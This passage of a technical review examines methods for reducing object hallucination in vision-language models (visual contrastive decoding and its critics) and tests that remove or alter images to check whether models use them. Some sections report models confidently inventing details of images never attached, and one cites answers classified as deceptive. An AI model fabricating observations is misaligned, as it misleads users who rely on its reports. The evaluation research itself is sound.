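The figures are the shares of answers with a hallucination. Neither addition alone lowers any of the four, but together they lower all of them. This would be expected if the gain term simply weakens the degraded preference without the guard. The improvements are small. On about 1,000 AMBER images, the full method gives 11 to 14 fewer faulty answers than the baseline. The advantage was larger when the researchers randomly masked half of the captions during training. In that test, 8.4% of Qwen2-VL-2B's Object HalBench answers contained a false object with C²-DPO, compared with 13.0% for the baseline.

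The main experiment removes the caption, not the image, so it tests whether a model uses a piece of text. The appendix includes versions that remove the image or cover it in noise. With these changes, C²-DPO did better than the baseline on Object HalBench (1.6% and 1.7%, against 2.5%) but slightly worse on AMBER (18.2% and 18.1%, against 17.5%). Ko and colleagues suggest that degrading the image weakens the comparison because it removes the main evidence for the answer, while removing the caption leaves the image as a stable source.

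The guard may also be less suitable when the image is missing. If only the caption is missing, the picture still supports "torus", so the model should keep preferring it to "sphere". If both are missing, the guard would train the model to prefer "torus" without any evidence. The image versions of C²-DPO avoid this extreme because they keep the caption. Even so, both answers being compared are definite, and no term in the loss makes the model more likely to admit doubt.

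## Contrastive decoding with a corrupted image

A corrupted image can also help without any training, while the model writes its answer. Contrastive decoding chooses each word by comparing the model's predictions for the real input with its predictions for a corrupted one. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version for images, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They assume that a model relies more on its language prior when the image is unclear, so subtracting its predictions for an unclear image should remove the prior's influence.

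### Two predictions for every word

VCD works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every word before a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It has five steps:

1. Make a noisy copy $m'$ of the real image $m$.
2. Run the model on the real image, the question and the answer so far, and record the logits.
3. Run it again with the noisy copy and the same text.
4. Combine the two sets of logits, discard implausible words and choose the next word.
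5. Add that word to both inputs and return to step 2.

The combined score of a word $y$ is

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid m) - \alpha\, z(y \mid m')$$

where $z$ is the logit and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast. With $\alpha = 0$ the model decodes as usual. Leng and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$, which doubles the first logit and subtracts the second. This is the same as adding the difference between the two logits to the original one. Apart from a constant shared by all words, that difference is the gap from the image-pair loss, measured for a single word.

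The noise comes from the forward process of image generators, which degrades a picture in small steps:

$$m_t = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\; m_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\; \epsilon_t$$

Each step slightly scales down the image's pixel values and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon_t$. The paper gives $\gamma = 0.1$, but $\gamma$ cannot be constant across steps. If it were, only 0.5% of the original signal would remain after 100 steps, whereas the paper's charts show the model's predictions changing gradually over several hundred steps. Anyone reproducing the method would be better off using the noise schedule in the released code.

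The paper's main illustration uses a picture of a black banana. With the clear image, "black" has a logit of 16.72 and "yellow" 11.27. With the noisy image, "black" has 12.57 and "yellow" 14.74. Contrasting the two gives "black" 20.87 and "yellow" 7.80, so the right word's lead over "yellow" grows from about 5 to about 13. But "black" was already ahead with the clear image, so a model that always picks the top word would have given the same answer without the contrast.

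The harder case is when the model is about to make a mistake. Suppose the image shows a table with a knife and a plate but no fork, and the model has just written "a knife and a". The logits below are invented, and the percentages are calculated over only "plate" and "fork".

| Prediction | "fork" | "plate" | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 5.0 | 4.5 | "fork", 62% |
| Copy with moderate noise | 5.2 | 2.5 | "fork", 94% |
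| Contrast with moderate noise | 4.8 | 6.5 | "plate", 85% |
| Copy with heavy noise | 3.0 | 3.5 | "plate", 62% |
| Contrast with heavy noise | 7.0 | 5.5 | "fork", 82% |

Moderate noise hides the plate but leaves the outline of a table, so the model guesses "fork" and the contrast corrects the error. Heavy noise hides the table too, so nothing in the picture suggests cutlery. The probability of "fork" then falls more than that of "plate", and the contrast boosts "fork" as if the real image supported it.

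With $\alpha = 1$, the new lead of "fork" is twice its lead with the real image minus its lead with the noisy one. The contrast therefore corrects this mistake only if noise raises the lead above 1.0, and it reinforces the mistake whenever noise lowers the lead below 0.5. VCD works if hallucinations come from the text alone, but the subtraction can make them worse if something visible in the picture prompts them, as a table prompts "fork".

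### The plausibility constraint

Subtraction can also promote absurd words. If "pixel" had a logit of −2 with the real image and −12 with the noisy one, its combined score would be 8, higher than that of "plate" in the corrected case. Leng and colleagues prevent this with the adaptive plausibility constraint, which they took from earlier work on text. It keeps a word only if

$$p(y \mid m) \ge \beta \max_w p(w \mid m)$$

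so with their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a word needs at least a tenth of the top word's probability with the real image. "Plate" has 61% of the probability of "fork" and stays. "Pixel" has less than 0.1% and goes.

In the paper's tests, contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random MSCOCO questions from 83.3% to 87.7%. On the hardest questions, about likely but absent objects, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.9%. On those questions, the model recognised 83% of the objects that were present, up from 73%, but the precision of its "yes" answers fell from 83% to 79%. These figures imply that it said "yes" to about 22% of absent objects, up from 15%, so it hallucinated more even though its accuracy improved. InstructBLIP, another open model, improved in the intended way, with fewer false "yes" answers and almost no change in the objects it recognised.

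All these comparisons use direct sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. The usual alternative for questions with one right answer is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. The choice of direct sampling as the baseline later became central to the criticism.

### M3ID and the fading image

M3ID (Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding) removes the image instead of adding noise. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) first measured how much a model's next-word predictions change when the image is missing. They used the Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical predictions and one for predictions with no overlap. As LLaVA's captions grew longer, the average distance fell and the number of invented objects rose.

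The two trends fit the idea that the model gradually stops using the image, but they do not prove it. Later words can often be predicted from earlier ones that already describe the image. Once a caption mentions a stove and a fridge, for example, the model can predict "kitchen" without using the image again. Models may also describe the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones last, which would produce more errors near the end even if the model used the image equally throughout.

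M3ID responds by strengthening the contrast as the text grows. At token $t$, the score is

$$\log p(y \mid m) + \big(e^{\lambda t} - 1\big)\big[\log p(y \mid m) - \log p(y)\big]$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability without the image. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the setting that worked best, the weight on the bracket is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. The bracket is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the image. M3ID skips the correction when the model is already confident of the next word, so that it doesn't penalise words such as "of" that need no picture.

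The share of LLaVA-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 17.5% to 13.8%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 53.3% to 55.1%. With two methods that use a constant weight, 16.2% and 14.8% of captions had an invented object. A much higher $\lambda$ of 0.1 gave 16.3% and cut the share of real objects mentioned to 45.5%, because the method then avoids anything predictable. For example, it might describe a dog on a leash but leave out the man holding it.

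On POPE, M3ID raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.8% to 77.5%. This older LLaVA model answered "yes" to 84% of the questions, although "yes" was the correct answer to only half of all questions. M3ID reduced that share to 62%. A general shift towards "no" would also have raised the model's accuracy.

### Other things to subtract

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image intact and corrupts the prompt. It assigns the model a misleading role, such as a confused object detector, and subtracts the resulting prediction. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves both inputs unchanged and, after the first few layers, keeps only the visual tokens that received the least attention. It then subtracts the prediction made from those tokens. The second pass takes less compute than VCD's because it processes far fewer visual tokens and repeats only the later layers.

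Cross-image contrastive decoding subtracts the model's prediction for a different picture from its prediction for the real one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* that a noisy copy still contains part of the real content, so subtracting its prediction weakens the influence of that content. The prediction for an unrelated picture reflects the same language prior but little of the real content. Their method retrieves the least similar image from a collection of about 40,000, although a random one works about as well. When the two predictions are nearly the same, the method skips the subtraction, on the assumption that grammar probably determines the next word.

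This method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's long captions that contained an invented object from 54.6% to 43.8%, while VCD raised it to 59.8%. The method also slightly increased recall. Unrelated images don't work well in MDPO training because they are too easy to tell apart from the original. That matters less here, because decoding doesn't train the model and uses the second image only to obtain the prior.

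No single corruption is best. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared noise, a missing image, an image shrunk to a thirty-second of its size and enlarged again, and an image edited to include the object in question. The edited images helped InstructBLIP most but did little for LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Lee et al. suggest combining all four, with weights based on how uncertain the model is about each.

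### More "yes" answers

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue that these methods improve POPE scores for reasons unrelated to hallucination. In their first tests, they used only greedy decoding, to remove the randomness of sampling. On random MSCOCO questions, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% and its share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46%, closer to the correct 50%. On the hard questions from GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time. VCD raised that to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

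VCD pushes the final answer towards "yes" because it subtracts a prediction that leans towards "no". Given only the noisy MSCOCO pictures, the model answered "yes" 28% of the time, because it could no longer detect the objects. On these questions, noise mostly made the model miss objects, whereas VCD is based on the assumption that noise makes a model hallucinate them. In one example, LLaVA wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As the noise increased, its count fell to three, two and zero, and VCD returned the original wrong answer of four.

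Yin and colleagues then built two methods that were deliberately designed not to improve perception. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On random MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 87.6% accuracy with the first method and 89.6% with the second, compared with 88.6% with VCD. Neither method uses a second image, so a gain of this size on POPE is weak evidence that a method improves perception.

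### The effect of the constraint under sampling

Their other criticism concerns the plausibility constraint. In one example, LLaVA was asked about a phone that was not in the picture, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Greedy decoding always answers this correctly, while sampling is wrong about one time in eleven. The constraint removes any answer with a probability below 9.12%, so sampling always gives "no", even without the contrast.

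To measure this effect, Yin and colleagues tested sampling with the constraint alone on GQA questions. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points across three models and three question types. VCD, which includes the constraint, raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points and did better than the constraint alone in all nine comparisons. The constraint therefore explains much of the gain, though less than the "nearly all" that the paper claims.

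Another sampling effect may account for part of the remainder. If the noisy image favours neither answer, VCD with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the logits, which squares the odds. An answer's probability would rise from 70% to 84%, for example, and sampling would move closer to greedy decoding without any information from the second image. This would help explain why VCD beat the constraint alone even on hard GQA questions, where its shift towards "yes" should have done harm.

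VCD raised the share of captions with an invented object in both caption tests, from 21.6% to 25.4% under greedy decoding and from 23.2% to 25.8% under sampling. The constraint alone lowered the share under sampling to 22.4%.

### Does the correction follow the hallucination?

Yin and colleagues looked only at outputs, but Bendre, Gupta and colleagues looked inside the model in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026). They put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and studied its "yes" answers, of which about 260 were hallucinations and 3,453 were correct. For each, they measured how far the contrast moved the model towards or away from "yes". A useful correction would push hallucinated answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone.

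They summarise the result as an AUC, here the probability that the contrast pushes a randomly chosen hallucinated "yes" further towards "no" than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means the correction is unrelated to hallucination. An artificial correction, built from a classifier that uses the model's activations to predict whether the object is present, scored about 0.88, so the test can detect a good correction.

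| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | Average shift, correct "yes" | Hallucinations pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The shifts are in log-odds, and positive numbers favour "yes". VCD shifted almost every hallucination toward "yes", which is the wrong direction, by about as much as it shifted the correct answers. ICD shifted hallucinations in the right direction, but far too weakly to overturn the typical "yes", which had a margin of 3.16. Like VCD, SID favoured "yes" for both groups, though only half as strongly for the hallucinations as for the correct answers.

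Bendre and colleagues attribute the weak results to evidence of the object that remains in the corrupted pass. A simple classifier could still predict from that pass whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.78 for VCD and 0.94 for ICD. Subtracting the corrupted pass therefore removes much of the evidence.

They conclude that the correction carries no information about hallucination. That is fair for VCD but too strong for SID, which contains a modest signal hidden by its general push towards "yes". They point out that hallucination explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shifts, but only 7% of the "yes" answers were hallucinations, and a group that small can explain little of the total variation even when its average shift is clearly different.

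A second control tests whether that signal is useful. The researchers replaced the contrast with the same number for every question. The best constant, +0.84 in favour of "yes", gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. They chose this constant using the correct answers, which gives it an advantage. But replacing each method's varying shifts with their average doesn't require the correct answers, and this raised VCD to 86.5% and SID to 86.4%, while ICD fell by 0.1 points. This control also covers the "no" answers that the first test left out, so it would have shown a benefit from a method that was good at finding overlooked objects.

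### Captions and random noise

Bendre and colleagues compared the methods against greedy decoding and against the constraint alone by having three models caption 500 MSCOCO images. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained an invented object, with $\beta = 0.1$ wherever the constraint applies.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
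| Sampling with the constraint | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for all three models. VCD did worse than its constraint alone on every model, so the contrast cancelled some of the constraint's benefit. SID beat the constraint alone only on LLaVA. The newer models make far fewer mistakes than LLaVA, and on those models VCD and SID both lost most of the improvement from the constraint.

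But the constraint doesn't turn sampling into greedy decoding at this setting. Bendre and colleagues measured the vocabulary overlap between answers on a scale from zero to one. LLaVA's sampled answers had an overlap of 0.34 with its greedy ones. The constraint raised this to 0.41 with $\beta = 0.1$, and only $\beta = 1$ brought it to 0.97. In long texts, removing the least likely words seems to help even when much of the randomness remains.

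One test replaces the contrast with random noise of the same average and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the figure was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. Both noise figures are above the 50.0% of greedy decoding, so the noise did not improve captions. The paper describes one random draw at each step, and if every candidate word received the same draw, the probabilities would not change at all. The safer reading is that VCD's contrast did worse than making almost no change to decoding, and that SID's did no better than that.

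Bendre and colleagues also examined the ten most likely words at each step and counted how often the contrast raised the logits of real and invented objects. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, it moved most of both kinds in the same direction. Adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between real and invented objects is more informative than the direction. This difference was close to zero for VCD and ICD, while SID favoured real objects in all three models, by 0.3 to 0.7. This again suggests a weak signal in SID, although it did not improve SID's captions on the newer models.

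### Defences from 2026

Some newer methods change the corrupted input so that it removes the relevant evidence. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) uses DINO, a model trained on images alone, to find the most prominent parts of a picture, covers them with a plain colour, and subtracts the prediction for the masked picture. On POPE's random questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 84.7% with regular decoding, 87.6% with VCD and 89.5% with this masking method. On the hard questions, the figures were 77.4%, 79.4% and 81.9%.

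The masks clearly improve on VCD's noise, but the study doesn't report results for greedy decoding or a constant shift, the controls needed to answer the critics. By default the mask covers 80% of the image, which will often hide the object being asked about, so the corrupted pass probably leans towards "no", as it does with noise. The printed formula also has a reversed sign and, taken literally, would mask the least prominent fifth of the image instead.

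*ASCD* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger defence because it includes greedy baselines. The method changes the model's attention rather than the image. One pass strengthens attention in the parts of the network that tend to neglect the image, and the other weakens attention to the most important visual tokens. With greedy decoding, ASCD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object from 53.2% to 35.6%, while VCD raised it to 56.8%. On Qwen2.5-VL, ASCD reduced the share from 31.2% to 24.4%.

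Near-greedy sampling cannot explain these drops. A constant shift toward "yes" could produce ASCD's gain on POPE, from 85.4% to 86.5% for LLaVA, but it would not remove invented objects from captions. Mentioning fewer objects might remove them, and the main results do not include recall, which would help test this. ASCD strengthens attention in the first pass, before any subtraction, so the improvement may come more from that change than from the contrast. Cross-image decoding's 43.8% on LLaVA is also lower than the greedy results of 50.0% and 53.2% in the other two studies, but Zhao and colleagues compared it only with sampling.

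The case against VCD is therefore strong and covers both yes-or-no questions and captions. It is less complete for methods that subtract something other than a noisy image.

### What carries over to training

The image-pair loss also compares real and corrupted inputs, but each training pair includes an answer already known to be correct. Contrastive decoding has no such answer, so it boosts any word that scores higher with the real image than with the corrupted one, including "fork" in the heavy-noise case. The loss boosts "plate" in both cases and never rewards "fork" directly. Training also changes the weights, and the finished model answers from the real image alone, so it need not inherit VCD's errors.

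Some training methods use contrastive decoding to write preferred answers, so if the contrast strengthens a hallucination, training teaches the model to prefer it. Favero and colleagues generated preferred answers with M3ID and rejected ones by running the model without the image, then ran DPO on 10,000 such pairs. After training, 13.5% of LLaVA-7B's captions contained an invented object, almost the same as the 13.8% from M3ID alone, though POPE accuracy rose from 70.3% to 74.4%. P2-DPO also takes some of its preferred answers from contrastive decoding.

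Yin and colleagues' finding about noise also matters for image pairs. When the correct answer is "no, there is no phone", a noisy copy of the image makes the model more likely to give that answer, so the pair is a false negative. Yes-or-no questions about absent objects are therefore poorly suited to training with noisy images, unless an edit adds the object.

These controls also apply to trained models. A higher POPE score could come from a new balance between "yes" and "no" answers, which the constant-shift control would reveal. As an equivalent of the random-noise test, researchers could swap the real and corrupted images in a random half of the pairs, train on the result, and see whether benchmark scores still improve.

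## Tests that remove or change the image

A model that makes fewer false statements after training may have learned to use the image, or it may only have learned to write less or to answer "no" more often. An image-ablation test helps distinguish these cases by removing, blanking or swapping the image while keeping the question the same, then measuring how much the answers depend on the image.

### What each change can show

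| Change to the input | What a change in the answers shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The model uses the image in some way | The model may decline to answer or switch to another format |
| Gray canvas | The model uses the image's content, not just the presence of visual tokens | A blank picture is unlike most training data |
| Noise or blur | The answer depends on detail that the damage removed | The damage may leave the evidence visible, or the model may describe the damage |
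| A different image | The answer depends on which picture the model receives | The new picture may support the same answer, and it differs in many ways at once |
| The same image with one fact changed | The answer depends on that fact | Such pairs are hard to make, and an edit can leave traces |

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about kitchen photographs correctly, and 50% without the photographs. The drop shows that the model uses the photographs, but it may only recognise a kitchen and then guess that the table has a cup and a plate on it. Removing only the cup from a photograph would test whether its answers depend on what is on the table.

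High accuracy without the image is also ambiguous, because it may show that the benchmark's questions can be guessed. A model that guesses "sphere" without a picture of the football might still use the picture when it has one, and answer "torus" for the ring-shaped football.

Different tests can give different results for the same model. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, solved 17.5% of a set of geometry problems with the diagram, 9.0% with a gray canvas and 6.8% with no image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version answered as if the picture supported the question when it did not. It did so for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and 24% of wrong images from a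 different domain.

A low rate of unsupported answers can also mislead. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports that Phi-3.5-Vision had a low rate because it called nearly every image unrelated to the question, and its accuracy was only about 47%. These tests therefore also need a score on the real images.

### Descriptions of absent images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) studies how models answer questions about images that were never attached. The researchers call a reply a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates and paintings. They sent each question without an image or any hint that one was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added an instruction to answer from the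 image. GPT-5 then checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

The models tested, all from 2025, were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described absent images more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100% for most models. Adding a line that said the message had one attachment also raised it sharply. The models noticed missing images more often in chat interfaces than through the same companies' APIs, but the line about an attachment largely removed that difference.

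The models invented specific details. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a nonexistent crowd photograph. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and melanoma. This may be partly because the researchers told the model in the prompt that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis.

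The automated judge may make errors because it receives only the reply. Ahmed and colleagues ran the same judging prompt on a smaller model and compared its labels with human labels. They agreed well on blank images, which supports using the judge for Phantom-0. On wrong images, however, the judge often labeled an accurate description of the substitute image as a mirage.

Phantom-0 measures whether a model detects that an image is missing. This matters if an upload fails in a hospital, but a model could fail the test and still use every image it receives.

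### How much accuracy remains without images

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images, to see how much mirages inflate benchmark scores. Without the images, the models kept on average 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with them. The range across individual benchmarks was 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

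The paper also states that, in every combination of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding images, but its own counts appear to include exceptions. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32%) correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

A simple ratio also gives credit for luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that tosses a coin scores 50% without seeing anything. Ye and colleagues remove this effect with chance-corrected retention:

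$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is accuracy without the image, $a_{\text{image}}$ is accuracy with it, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Suppose a model scores 0.70 with the image and 0.45 without it on four-option questions, where $c$ is 0.25. The raw ratio is 0.45/0.70, or 0.64. Subtracting chance from both scores gives a corrected value of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44, so the model keeps less than half of its above-chance accuracy without the image.

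The correction can change how benchmarks compare. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the raw ratios were almost the same on BLINK (0.83) and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark (0.85), but the corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66. BLINK therefore depends much more on its images than its raw ratio suggests.

Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to apply the correction to three models on three benchmarks. Each cell below gives the raw ratio, then the corrected one. The correction uses a chance accuracy of 25% for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, and 20% for the other two.

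| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.73 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.25 |

The correction lowers the average from 0.63 to 0.47, which is still high for benchmarks meant to test vision, especially since MMMU-Pro already excludes questions that text-only models could solve. However, the correction assumes that the model always picks an option. A refusal scores zero, which is below chance, so Gemini 3 Pro's low values could partly reflect a greater tendency to decline to answer. The correction also accounts only for random guessing, so well-informed guesses still count towards retention.

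Asadi and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from the wording of questions alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the benchmark's private test set, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

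The result shows that ReXVQA's questions contain patterns that reveal many of the answers. It doesn't show that the larger models use those patterns, since, unlike the text model, they weren't trained on 100,000 similar questions. The radiologists didn't have that practice either, so their lower score isn't evidence that a text model can replace them.

### Silent removal, guessing and B-Clean

Benchmark makers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with silent removal in 23 subjects, higher with the instruction to guess in five, and tied in two.

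The researchers suggest that the model works in two modes, and that it can exploit hidden patterns in a benchmark only when the image is removed without telling it. That is possible, but the test covers one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason. That prompt might just make the model more cautious. In either case, filtering a benchmark by asking models to guess will leave in some questions that they can answer without the image.

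Their alternative, B-Clean, removes the images without telling the models and deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with their images. An optional step also deletes questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the benchmark's patterns. Without that step, B-Clean kept 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

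Many of those deletions could be due to luck. If three models guessed independently at random on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them. B-Clean deleted 74% and 77% of the questions in the two benchmarks with five options. Adding more models deletes more questions, even if none has learned anything about the benchmark.

Ahmed and colleagues found a clearer sign of this problem when they applied the rule to five models. The rule flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, but it would have flagged 70% if the models had guessed at random. It flagged 18% of open-ended questions, a more meaningful figure because lucky guesses are rare on those questions.

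The filter also distorts scores on the questions it keeps. On MicroVQA, accuracy with images fell from 62–69% to 15% for GPT-5.1, 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 23% for Gemini 3 Pro, close to the 20% expected by chance. Asadi and colleagues see such drops as a sign that guessing had inflated the original scores. But B-Clean deletes every question that a model guesses correctly without the image. If the model falls back on the same guess when an image doesn't help it, that guess will be wrong on every remaining question, and its accuracy can drop below chance. A model that declines to answer without an image avoids part of this penalty.

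Asadi and colleagues also report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. In both cases, two models swapped places and ended up one or two points apart on roughly 430 or 510 questions. Differences that small could easily be noise. They acknowledge that B-Clean depends on the chosen set of models and supports only relative comparisons among them.

### Results on other models

Some tests find lower mirage rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training in which the company removed important content, such as an image, from requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts, and classified 9% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5 as deceptive, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

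The type of question may explain part of the difference from Phantom-0. Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models. Without images, the models on average answered 86% of the MicroVQA questions and almost never declined. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, they answered 39%, declined 43% and returned nothing for the rest. Models seem more likely to point out a missing image when the question asks them to read something and offers no answer options. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images, so these results are weak evidence about it.

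All of these models are older than GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which Vankadaru and DuTell tested on surprising pictures. Mirage rates in current models could be quite different.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

A test that removes the image cannot show directly whether a model ignored an image it did receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

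The researchers compared each model's responses with and without the image. If the answers matched and the wording was similar, they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the response without the image stated that an image was needed, they labelled the response with the image as non-mirage-like. They rephrased each question in four ways. When this produced both labels for the same image, they kept one response of each kind as a training pair for linear classifiers. The pairing makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by recognising the topic.

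The classifiers used activations from the image-present run to distinguish the two kinds of response with 65 to 75% accuracy for Ovis and 57 to 72% for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 58 to 67% for Ovis and 45 to 59% for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to contain a modest signal beyond the wording.

Accuracy rose as high as 97% when the classifiers used the difference between activations with and without the image. But the labels come from comparing the same two runs, and in every non-mirage example the model's output without the image expressed doubt, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting that doubt.

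The labels are also uncertain. A model that answers "sphere" for an ordinary football both with and without the picture gets a mirage-like label, even if it used the picture when it was shown.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two causes. The model may answer from textual bias without using visual information, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, which they call a spurious image. To support this, they measured how much the question's text raises the probability of the correct answer, compared with a bare prompt. For Ovis, the log-probability rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. They infer that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images. But the text could also push the model towards a wrong answer, and this measure would not count that as textual bias.

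The abstract presents the two causes as a finding, but the body calls them a hypothesis and the evidence correlational. If the two causes are distinct, removing textual shortcuts from training data might not prevent spurious images.

### Pairs with one fact changed

Changing a single fact in the image gives more specific evidence, because the new answer has to come from that fact. Ye and colleagues built pairs of images this way from plots of labelled points. For one pair, the task is to give the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In the first plot, that point is K8, at (−1, −1). In the second, K8 is at (6, −1) and everything else is the same, so the correct answer changes from −1 to 6.

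A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both versions correctly. If $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 for a correct answer to each version of pair $j$ and 0 for a wrong one, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

With greedy decoding, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both images in a pair. At least one of those answers is wrong, so every product in the sum is zero. The same model could score 50% on ordinary accuracy by being right about one image in each pair. If it samples its answers at random, it may get some pairs right by luck, but no more than a quarter on average.

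Results on the two kinds of test can differ widely. Without images, Gemma 3 kept about three-quarters of its accuracy on free-form questions from ViRL39K, a collection of training questions, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both models scored zero on the coordinate pairs without images.

A model may fail on a pair because it misreads the plot or because it relies on a strong prior, and pair accuracy does not distinguish between the two. Pair accuracy also gives credit only for changed answers, so Ye and colleagues add pairs in which the image changes but the answer should stay the same. These pairs identify models that change their answer whenever the image changes.

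In 2017, Goyal and colleagues built a balanced visual question answering dataset, in which each question comes with two similar photographs that have different answers. If most bananas in photographs are yellow, a model can often guess "yellow" correctly without using the image, but that guess cannot be right for both photographs in a pair.

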